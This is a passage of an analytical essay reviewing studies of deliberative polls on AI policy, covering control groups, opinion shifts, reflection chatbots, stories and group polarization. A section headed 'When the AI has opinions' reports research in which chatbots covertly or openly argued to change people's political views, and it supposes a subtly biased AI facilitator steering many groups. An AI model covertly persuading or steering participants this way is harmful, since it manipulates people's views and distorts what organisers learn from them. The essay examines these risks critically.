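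The researchers sorted 2,199 remarks into 14 types. They rated the quality of each discussion by how far the group considered different perspectives and brought them together. Discussions tended to be better when people supported their position with feelings or personal experience (p = 0.005) and when they admitted that a question was difficult (p = 0.04). Facts and policies may also have helped (p = 0.06). Personal stories were more likely to lead to evidence in the best discussions and to talk about procedure in the worst.

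Discussions were worse when people did more "building on ideas", which meant summarising, rephrasing or extending what someone else had said (p = 0.04). Kim and colleagues suggest that much of this was superficial agreement. An example in their coding scheme is "So, you're saying a robot needs to act like a robot." This complicates the evidence on nudges. Building on earlier statements was one of the four things GPT-4 gave credit for, so a remark could score well on that measure without adding much.

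These are correlations, and with 14 types of remark to test, one or two results with p-values near 0.04 could easily be chance. The researchers allowed for differences between groups but not between dilemmas, so a harder dilemma might have led people to admit that it was hard and to discuss it more thoroughly. Invitations based on the results would still be easy to try. A nudge could ask "Has anything like this ever happened to you?" or add that it's fine to be unsure. Most people can answer these without knowing how an image generator works. The Stanford platform already picks its texts at random, so its developers could see which get the most replies.

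### When the AI has opinions

An AI that helps people speak can also influence what they think, particularly if it argues with them. In Song and colleagues' experiment, participants talked to a chatbot before they talked to a human. By the end of the chatbot conversation, 16 of the 27 people (59%) whose chatbot disagreed with them had changed their stance, compared with 9 of 29 (31%) with the balanced chatbot and 9 of 27 (33%) with the one that always agreed. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change.

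The difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, but only without a correction for three comparisons. The difference between the disagreeing and agreeable chatbots wasn't significant even without that correction, although it is marked as significant in the paper's summary table. A third of people changed their answer after talking to a chatbot that supported everything they said, so some of the change in every group probably had little to do with persuasion. People also trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, rating it 4.6 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for the balanced one.

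Larger experiments provide strong evidence that language models can persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Some models were more persuasive than others, so an organiser's choice of model could affect the result of a deliberation.

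AI seems to change people's views much more when it argues openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against some people's opinion of universal basic income over eight weeks. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved views about ten times as much.

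Organisers should still worry about an AI with a slight hidden bias, as well as one that debates with participants. The covert chatbot argued its case only when the subject came up, and most people don't spend much time talking to a chatbot about universal basic income. In a deliberation, everyone spends an hour or more on the chosen subject. An AI facilitator that summarised one side's arguments a little more clearly would have many chances to influence participants, and its influence might be closer to that of the single focused conversation. No experiment described here has tested this.

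An AI's bias could also do more damage than a person's. A persuasive participant affects one room, while the same AI may run forty rooms and push them all in the same direction. When organisers combined the results, the bias would look like agreement among forty independent groups.

The Stanford platform limits the risk by having no AI that speaks as a member or moderator, and its nudges can quote only arguments that people have checked beforehand. The nudges still steer the discussion somewhat. They are useful when nobody in the group had thought about an argument, but the software will also keep recommending an argument that the group has ignored because everyone thinks it's weak.

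## Do participants change their views after hearing others?

Deliberative Polls usually measure opinion shift on a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly support"). Organisers normally report the change in participants' average rating of each proposal.

### What an average can hide

Suppose four people discuss whether an image generator should show as many female CEOs as male ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
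|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Dev | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 |

All four participants changed their rating by two or three points (2.5 on average), but the average rating stayed the same because the increases and decreases cancelled out. The number of people in favour fell from two to one. An organiser who looked only at the average rating would conclude that the discussion had no effect.

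Opposite movements also cancelled out at Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots, a Deliberative Poll with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Spanish participants moved 0.78 points towards wanting humanlike chatbots, while German participants moved 0.43 points the other way. Ratings fell slightly in Brazil and the United States, so the average change across the four countries was only 0.03. Within Brazil, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 59.9% to 62.7% among men and fell from 52.7% to 48.8% among women. In the United States, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved slightly towards each other, which an overall average would also hide.

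Changes in percentages have the same problem. The share of Spanish participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, and Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds. But 16% is the smallest share that could have changed their minds. The increase would also have been 16 points if 26% had started wanting humanlike chatbots and 10% had stopped.

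Looking at individuals doesn't fully solve this, because opinions also drift from day to day, as many of OpenAI's grant teams found. Ben may have moved from 4 to 2 just because he was in a worse mood. Random changes like this tend to cancel out in the group's average rating, but they all add to the average size of individual changes. To measure how much a discussion moved individuals, researchers would need to check whether participants' ratings changed more than those of people who didn't take part. Gelauff and colleagues write that researchers usually analyse opinion shifts in aggregate. We therefore know much more about how far averages moved than about how many people changed their minds.

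### What a control group adds

A control group answers both surveys but doesn't take part in the event. If its answers change too, the cause is probably something else, such as the news or having seen the questions before. Researchers therefore subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants' average after − before) − (control group's average after − before)

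One proposal at the 2023 forum was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to give them a better experience, even without informing them. American participants' average rating of this proposal fell by 0.97 points, while the control group's fell by 0.37. The forum's estimated effect was therefore a drop of 0.60 points, and more than a third of the participants' shift would probably have happened without the forum.

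Comparing participants with the control groups, which had 1,108 members in total, makes a big difference to the results. Among American participants, ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared with the control group. The change differed significantly from the control group's on only four of these. This is partly because the control group's ratings changed too, and partly because subtracting that change adds the control group's random error. For example, support rose by 0.41 among American participants for letting users control how predictable a chatbot is, and it didn't rise at all in the control group, but the difference wasn't significant.

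The comparison also falls short of a proper experiment. The organisers divided people who had expressed interest in the forum into an invited group and a control group. About 39% of the invited group took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than completing a survey, so the participants may have been more interested in AI than the controls, or more willing to change their minds.

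A further problem with the German results is that participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. The forum appears to have had a significant effect on eight proposals, but five of these are among the 13, and in all five the change narrowed the original gap. Differences that arise by chance tend to shrink when people answer again, whether or not anyone has deliberated. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, and about half of it came from a fall in the control group's rating.

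Comparing participants with a control group measures the effect of the whole event. Participants had briefing materials and expert talks as well as discussion, and the control group had none of these. Even a perfect control group therefore wouldn't show that participants changed their views because they heard one another.

### What moved at the 2023 forum

The most consistent changes were about past conversations. These are the ratings for using them without informing the user:

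| | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | 5.75 | 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | 5.07 | 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.60 |

The effect was significant everywhere except Germany. In Spain and the United States, more participants favoured the proposal than opposed it before the forum, but the reverse was true afterwards. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support fell by about 30 percentage points, though this group had only about 50 participants.

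Participants became more supportive of using past conversations, provided users know about it and can see and delete their chat history. Average support rose from 7.32 to 8.15 in Spain, from 6.98 to 7.50 in the United States, from 7.95 to 8.27 in Brazil and from 7.60 to 7.84 in Germany. After subtracting the controls' changes, the effect was again significant in every country but Germany. No other proposal had a significant effect in more than two countries.

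Some shifts were about how to achieve something most participants already wanted. Before the forum, only 4% to 12% of participants, depending on the country, thought chatbots didn't need to tell users they were bots. But the share who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. Many seem to have switched to occasional reminders, as support for these rose from 27% to 37% in the United States and from 29% to 43% in Spain.

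The forum moved participants in some countries in opposite directions. One proposal was that chatbots should draw on international organisations even when these conflict with local or national perspectives. Compared with the controls, Brazilian participants moved 0.55 points against it and Spanish participants moved 0.49 points towards it.

Participants' views hardly changed on other questions, such as whether people should be able to use a chatbot's help in their relationships only if the other person knows about it.

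| | Before | After | Effect after subtracting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.26 | 6.60 | +0.02 |
| Germany | 6.63 | 6.42 | −0.09 |
| Spain | 5.84 | 6.01 | +0.18 |
| United States | 5.91 | 5.92 | +0.06 |

There was also no significant effect in any country on participants' views about whether chatbots should use people's online activity with their permission, or whether a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to say things some people find offensive.

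Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are noteworthy too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is fair for participants who weighed those arguments and weren't persuaded. But averages alone can't show that this happened, because an average can also stay the same when individual changes cancel out or when people press "Move On" before discussing the proposal properly.

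### The polls on AI agents

In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should behave. The study also had a control group of 1,033, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants considered 19 proposals. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that they preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour, and wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. The summary gives no before-and-after figures for the proposals, so it doesn't show which ones participants changed their views on most and least.

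The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) measured participants' general opinion of AI before and after group discussion, using three combined questions about whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives.

| Poll | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
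| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Opinion of AI improved every time, though the control groups' changes haven't been subtracted from these figures. Developers also can't learn from them how AI should behave, because someone can become more positive about chatbots and still want them to ask permission before using old conversations.

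Participants didn't become more positive about everything. In 2024, they became less likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI, although in 2023 agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen from 43.6% to 54.2% in Spain and by smaller amounts in the other three countries.

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in another poll on AI agents, this one involving several companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to high-risk uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to learn about a user's culture by asking rather than guessing from location or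 language. Neither account compares these opinions with the first survey or mentions a control group, so participants may have held many of these views when they arrived.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on an October 2025 poll about regulating AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in work, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, whose AI law they were discussing, with control groups of 273 and 67. In a sample as small as Colorado's, only a large shift would stand out from chance. Judging by the 2023 results, it would need to be more than a point.

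### Frontier AI and smart glasses

The other November 2025 poll was about frontier AI and AI wearables, particularly glasses that can record what the wearer sees. It had 319 participants in the United States and 261 in India, with a control group in each country. The table shows some of the American results. For proposals about what the glasses should capture and who should decide how people use them, it includes the ones on which opinions changed most and least.

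| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 6.53 | 7.83 | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| There should be no rules at work or school | 3.42 | 2.29 | 26.8% | 17.4% |
| There should be no rules in public | 4.24 | 3.20 | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| People should decide for themselves in private | 7.48 | 8.30 | 70.3% | 83.5% |
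| The glasses should always be processing and decide alone what to capture | 3.12 | 2.35 | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Governments should decide in public | 4.05 | 4.25 | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| The glasses should choose what to capture but ask first | 5.57 | 5.61 | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| Governments should decide in private | 2.30 | 2.33 | 14.9% | 15.2% |

Only the changes in the first five averages are statistically significant. The control group's changes haven't been subtracted from these figures, so some of the shifts may be unrelated to the forum.

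Participants turned against having no rules in public, but they didn't settle on who should make the rules. Their average ratings for governments, companies, the glasses' AI assistant and the wearers each changed by about a third of a point or less, and none of these changes was significant. At work and school, where there was an obvious authority, participants moved strongly towards having it make the rules.

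Changes in support alone can be misleading because many people had no opinion at first. Support for glasses that ask before capturing anything rose by nearly five percentage points, but opposition also rose, from 29.4% to 32.9%, and the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%. The forum seems to have helped people form an opinion on this proposal without making it more popular. Support for glasses that decide on their own what to capture fell by only two points, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, one of the largest changes in the poll.

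Participants in India also gave the most support to users controlling what the glasses process and capture. But they slightly preferred governments to set the rules for public places, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. This difference between the two countries doesn't show that deliberation changed opinions in either one.

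### Before and after on Remesh

Konya and colleagues also looked for opinion shifts in their 2023 Remesh dialogues on medical advice, vaccines and wars. They asked participants before and after the first two dialogues in their process whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time.

Konya and colleagues call this basic evidence that participants updated their views. But the question was about the public, not about how AI should behave. Someone could be impressed by a few dozen thoughtful answers about vaccines and still want the assistant to do what they wanted at the start.

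Random drift is an unlikely explanation, since it would have lowered the share about as often as it raised it. However, Konya and colleagues don't report a control group for these questions, and participants had just spent the session giving their opinions on AI policy. Many presumably wanted to think this was useful. They may also have guessed which answer the organisers wanted.

In the final dialogue, participants said whether they supported the policy as a whole, then rated each clause and answered the first question again. Support again rose every time. Whether to support a policy is closer to a question about values, but rating the clauses also made people read the policy more carefully, so they may have discovered that they already agreed with it. To find out whether other people's views caused the increase, the researchers could have shown half the participants the policy without the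 public's reasons for and against it.

### Experiments in Norway, Finland and Nepal

People who turn up to deliberate may differ from people who only fill in surveys. Researchers can control for this by having everyone deliberate, but on different topics. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues did this in a Norwegian study that Gelauff and colleagues describe. One group discussed the use of AI in public services, and the other a different topic. Both groups had agreed to take part, logged in to the same platform and talked to strangers. If only the first group changed its views on AI, neither its willingness to take part nor the general experience of deliberating could explain the change.

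The AI group considered three uses: deciding where to settle refugees, helping unemployed people into work, and parole. Overall, participants became more supportive of using AI in these decisions after learning about them. Comparing them with the second group gives better evidence than comparing them with people who stayed at home, but the numbers were small. The Stanford platform's Norwegian deliberations in 2022 had 224 participants in total, split between the two groups. The comparison also can't separate the effect of hearing other participants from the effect of reading about the topic, because the second group neither read about AI nor discussed it.

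The Finnish experiment mentioned earlier randomly assigned people to talk in person, on video calls or on the Stanford platform, and found similar shifts in all three formats. The topics were drug policy and taxes on fuel and motoring, and 266 people used the platform. If the shifts came mainly from human moderators steering people, or from the pressure of sitting in the same room, they should have been smaller on the platform.

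A later experiment in Nepal compared in-person deliberation on agricultural policy with an audio-only version of the platform. The platform group had 268 participants and a single 90-minute session. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there, despite more technical problems.

These experiments give more reason to take online results seriously. But two formats can produce the same average shift while changing different people's minds. The briefing materials could also cause most of the shift in both formats.

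### Do the shifts last?

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab hopes its polls on AI will give companies "durable steers". Researchers would have to ask participants again months later to know whether their opinions had lasted. No such follow-up seems to have been published for any of the polls on AI.

The best-known follow-up is of America in One Room, a 2019 event where more than 500 registered voters spent a weekend deliberating about American politics. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed them and a control group again about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement.

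A single weekend can therefore have effects a year later, but someone can become more engaged with politics and still drift back to their old opinion on a particular policy. Views on AI may also be less stable than views on taxes or immigration, because the technology changes quickly. In the United States, the share of participants who were positive about AI before deliberating fell from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. These were different people at forums on different subjects, but the fall was larger than the increase during either forum. A company may not learn much about what people want now from the opinions they formed about chatbots in 2023.

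A follow-up survey on AI should be fairly easy to organise. *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says the lab planned calls with participants from every Meta forum since 2022 to explain what Meta had done with the results. The lab could send participants the original survey before each call, and the control group could receive it at the same time.

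### How often, how far and on what?

The best evidence comes from the 2023 forum, because Chang and colleagues published the control group's change for every proposal they compared. They compared 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. The forum had a statistically significant effect in 30 of them (21%), whereas chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11 of these effects, Germany 8, Brazil 7 and the United States 4.

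Ignoring direction, the average effect was about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, equivalent to three in ten participants moving by one point and the rest not moving. Random error alone would have produced an average of about 0.2. Only two effects were larger than a full point. However, small shifts could easily have gone undetected, since effects of around 0.4 points were rarely statistically significant.

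How often views moved depended on the subject.

| Subject of the proposals | Comparisons | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|
| Using past conversations | 12 | 7 |
| Telling users that they're talking to a bot | 4 | 2 |
| Humanlike behaviour and emotions | 16 | 4 |
| Answering questions outside the chatbot's purpose | 8 | 2 |
| Sources and perspectives | 40 | 7 |
| Predictability | 12 | 2 |
| Romance and relationships | 24 | 4 |
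| Using online activity, or standardised answers instead | 12 | 1 |
| Offensive content | 16 | 1 |

There were so few proposals on each subject that the wording of one or two could explain why views moved more on some subjects than on others. The first and last rows fit the idea that people change their minds about technical matters, such as what a chatbot stores, but not about moral ones, such as whether it may offend people. However, views on using people's online activity hardly moved, even though this raises much the same privacy issues as using their past conversations.

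The 2025 results on AI glasses probably wouldn't look larger than the 2023 results if we could compare them in the same way. In 2025, views changed significantly between the two surveys on nine of 22 proposals (41%) about what the glasses should capture and who should decide how people use them today. Among American participants in 2023, the figure was 16 of 36 (44%) before subtracting the control group's changes, and only a quarter of those 16 changes remained significant afterwards.

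Participants at the glasses forum mostly became more certain of views they already held. None of the 22 averages crossed the middle of the scale between the surveys. A company that followed the majority in the first survey would rarely have needed to change its plans after the second, but it would have learned that far more people objected to glasses that automatically choose what to capture.

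## Why do views change, and is the change an improvement?

Suppose Erin wanted an image generator's pictures of CEOs to match the workforce, and after a Deliberative Poll she wants an even split. She may have learned a fact, heard an argument she couldn't answer, been moved by another participant's story, or thought about the question properly for the first time. She may also have wanted to fit in with her group, or to give the organisers the answer she thought they wanted. The polls on AI don't show which of these reasons changed people's views, because participants got the briefing, the experts and the discussion together.

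Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of results.

| Cause of the shift | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| New facts | People who knew least shift most, and a briefing without discussion has much the same effect |
| New reasons | Shifts depend on which arguments people made in each group, and listeners move as well as speakers |
| Other people's experiences | A story moves people when the same argument without the story doesn't |
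| Private reflection | People shift before they talk to anyone |
| Pressure to agree | Members of a group move towards its majority, especially when the others can see their answers |
| Wish to please the organisers | People move towards whatever the organisers seem to favour, or report more change than their ratings show |

These patterns overlap. For example, the political scientist Marina Lindell cites studies in which people with less knowledge changed their opinions more. Learning new facts would produce this result, but so could pressure, because people who know little may hold their opinions loosely. Experiments that add one element at a time are more informative.

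### Reflection before discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues asked for people's views three times to separate private reflection from discussion. Each of the 1,173 American participants considered one of three policies: letting police use live facial recognition in public, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work or study, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

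Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale. The briefing can't explain the later shifts, because it came before the first rating. Participants then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- **AI-guided reflection.** They talked to a chatbot about their main reason for their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might think. The chatbot had instructions not to persuade, praise or criticise.
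- **Written reflection.** They answered much the same questions alone, in writing.
- **No reflection.** They watched an unrelated video.

They rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and gave a final rating. Everyone in a group had spent the seven minutes the same way.

| | AI-guided | Written | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 128 | 132 | 131 |
| Average change during the seven minutes | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
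| People who changed their rating during that time | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change from first rating to last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The averages count the size of each change and ignore its direction. Ratings changed by an average of 0.24 after the video, which had nothing to do with the policies, so this is roughly how much ratings change for no particular reason. Written reflection added only 0.06 to this, and the chatbot added 0.18.

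Ratings changed more during the group discussion than during the video or chatbot stage before it. Among people who had watched the video, ratings changed by an average of 0.70 during the discussion, nearly three times as much as during the video. Among those who had talked to the chatbot, they changed by 0.55. So the chatbot mostly affected when people changed their ratings, not how far they ended up from where they began. The changes in the chatbot group's two stages add up to 0.97, more than the group's overall change of 0.73, which means that some people moved one way while reflecting with the chatbot and back during the discussion.

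This seems to conflict with a 2003 study of a citizens' jury by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer. Li and colleagues cite it as finding that jurors' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion. But the jurors were learning about the issue in that early stage, while Li and colleagues' participants had read their briefing before the first measurement. New facts may explain much of the difference between the two results.

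On average, participants' views changed in the same direction in all three conditions, which makes it less likely that the chatbot was steering them. They moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting. This chatbot had careful instructions, so the reassurance doesn't extend to an ordinary one.

### Did reflection improve the discussion?

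Li and colleagues measured the quality of the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists designed for parliamentary debates. The version for this experiment has seven items.

| Item | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said | Responds to it |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good or the worst off |
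| Respect for groups | Only negative about the people affected | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for proposals | Only negative about others' proposals | Says something positive about them |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Consensus-building | Just holds a position | Offers a compromise on the policy itself |

A language model rated every relevant message on a set of items and added up the ratings. A group's score was the average total across its messages. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.19 points higher than groups that had reflected in writing, and both differences were statistically significant. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. Written reflection made no detectable difference.

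The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.27 points) but not in groups where everyone was on the same side (0.03). However, only 88 groups were one-sided, and the estimate for them is too uncertain to rule out an equally large benefit.

Google's Gemma both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of message it had encouraged. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores (a correlation of 0.88). Human raters agreed fairly well with Gemma on the total scores of individual messages (0.70), but hardly at all on respect for groups (0.05).

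The index also counts seeking compromise as part of a good discussion. Someone who says that police should never scan crowds, gives two complete reasons and answers every objection still gets no points for consensus-building. That may be appropriate for a parliament, which has to pass legislation, but a dialogue about values can succeed by making a disagreement clearer.

### Hearing recorded experiences

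*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people hear others' experiences without talking to them. Its 181 US participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritising domestic job applicants over foreign ones.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to first give a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Separately, they randomly assigned about half to see a map of the people interviewed, arranged by how much a language model predicted each would support the proposal. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to clips of those people describing their experiences. On average, they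 listened to about six minutes of audio.

The researchers then told everyone that the decision had gone against them. This was a deception to test whether people would accept a decision they disliked.

| Effect of seeing the map | Standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they had learned about the topic | 0.93 | < 0.001 |
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | < 0.001 |
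| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Saying that their own view had shifted | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Measured support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People who saw the map reported some change in their views, but their ratings of the policies didn't clearly change. Some may have reported a change to please the researchers. They may also have meant something that a rating can't measure, such as taking the other side more seriously. One participant said in a follow-up interview that knowing someone's background explained their opinion, "but I still disagree".

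Measuring average support could also have missed some changes. Supporters and opponents of a proposal each saw a crowd that leaned the other way. If both groups moved towards the crowd they saw, their changes would have partly cancelled out.

The map may have increased trust simply because it gave people an explanation. People who didn't see it got a decision with almost no explanation, and several found this suspicious. A page of written arguments might have increased trust as well, but no group in the experiment was given one.

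The hiring proposal resembles the CEO question, since both concern whether to correct for an existing inequality or leave it alone. But all the participants had worked for at least a year and could judge a story about wages or hiring against their own experience. Fewer people have comparable experience with an image generator's defaults. Opinions on the minimum wage are also older and more closely tied to political parties than most opinions about chatbots, so recorded experiences might change views on AI more easily. The result about trust is the most likely to carry over. A developer that rejects what some participants wanted could let them hear from the people who wanted something else. But nobody could reply to the recordings, so the study provides little evidence about live dialogue on any subject.

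### Stories and arguments on the doorstep

Door-to-door canvassing provides better evidence that stories can change attitudes. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people.

In the first experiment, some canvassers used only arguments in favour of immigrants. Others had the same conversation but also told a story about an immigrant's experience, asked for the voter's own stories, and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or on views about immigration policy. The conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

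The effect is small. If we picked one voter who had heard the stories and one who hadn't, the first would have the more accepting attitude about 52% of the time. But few methods of reducing prejudice have any effect that lasts for months. The failure of the arguments is also evidence that voters weren't just trying to please the researchers, since they could have done that after either kind of conversation.

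The first experiment didn't show which part of the exchange mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2021), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated three parts: voters recalling a similar experience of their own, talking about what someone they knew had been through, and hearing about another person's experience. Across three field studies, the effect was no weaker when voters only heard about another person's experience.

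That is one form of perspective-sharing, and it suggests that a nurse's story about every patient taking him for the doctor may influence a group more than a statistic about nurses would. But the canvassers all wanted to move people in the same direction. In a deliberation, a man who felt invisible as a nurse might argue for one policy and a woman who felt patronised by artificial diversity for another, and the effects of their stories might cancel out. A story also doesn't show how common an experience is, and a group may move toward one side only because that side has the best storyteller.

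### What moved listeners in online groups

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) offers a less controlled test in a more realistic setting. It uses transcripts from a 2021 Deliberative Poll to study 617 people, recruited with 38 American colleges and universities, who discussed political and economic reforms on the Stanford platform. GPT-4 rated 6,232 statements for novelty and "justification", and the newer GPT-4o rated whether each one supported or opposed the proposal.

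Groups in which people spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it. For each extra point of average support expressed, on a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), the group's average rating moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on average, on an eleven-point scale. Among people who said nothing about that proposal, the difference was still 1.2 points, so the pattern is probably not just speakers announcing changes of mind that the briefing had already caused. Everyone had the same briefing and the platform assigned people to rooms at random, so what listeners heard in their room most likely changed their views.

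Supportive statements that scored higher for justification went with larger shifts, but novelty made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments. Yet their justification score measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a vivid story with a weak connection to the proposal might score higher than a careful argument with no example. The result therefore fits Kalla and Broockman's finding about stories at least as well as it fits a theory about reasoning.

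Pressure to agree may also have changed people's views, because even in a supportive room, listeners learn which view is popular. Popularity alone doesn't easily explain why examples mattered, but the study had no control group and didn't randomly vary what people said.

### Does talking make groups more extreme?

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known case that deliberation can make opinions worse. He argues that groups tend to move further in the direction they already lean. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, will probably oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, a group whose median opinion is 6 on a scale from 0 to 8 will usually end up at 7, and one that starts at 3 will usually end up at 2.

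*Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* (Sunstein, 2007) attributes group polarization to peer pressure and pooled information. Pooled information can have this effect even if everyone is open-minded. Suppose four of the five people in a group favour an even split of CEOs, and each person knows two reasons for their view that the others haven't thought of. The group will hear eight reasons for the even split and two against it. Each member could weigh all ten fairly and still become more extreme, because most of the reasons they heard supported one side.

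An experiment in Colorado, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie), found the effect Sunstein describes. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that this was true even of opinions people gave anonymously, so they weren't just hiding their disagreement from the group.

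Deliberative Polls mix people with different views, and their results look very different. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analysed 21 of them, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each group's opinions on each issue as a separate case, which gave 2,601 cases, and measured three changes:

- **Becoming more alike:** the standard deviation of the group's ratings before the discussion, minus the standard deviation afterwards.
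- **Becoming more extreme:** how far the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it was already nearer to.
- **Domination:** how far the group's average moved towards the original average of its more advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income.

The table converts their results to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Change | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|
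| More alike | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.13 |
| More extreme | 45.4% | Moved 0.22 towards the middle |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | From 0.15 away to 0.08 towards |

Groups became only slightly more alike, even though individual ratings changed by about two points on average. Groups moved towards the middle more often than towards an extreme.

Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure would have produced strong trends in all three measures, so participants were probably weighing the merits. The results refute the claim that discussion always makes groups more extreme, but they are weaker evidence about how participants made up their minds. The averages would also show little pattern if members of each group followed whoever was most confident, and confident people were spread across all sides. Some of the two-point average change is also random, and random variation tends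 to bring unusually extreme groups back towards the middle. Fishkin and Luskin, who co-wrote the study, also helped to develop Deliberative Polling, although their measures are simple enough for anyone with the data to check.

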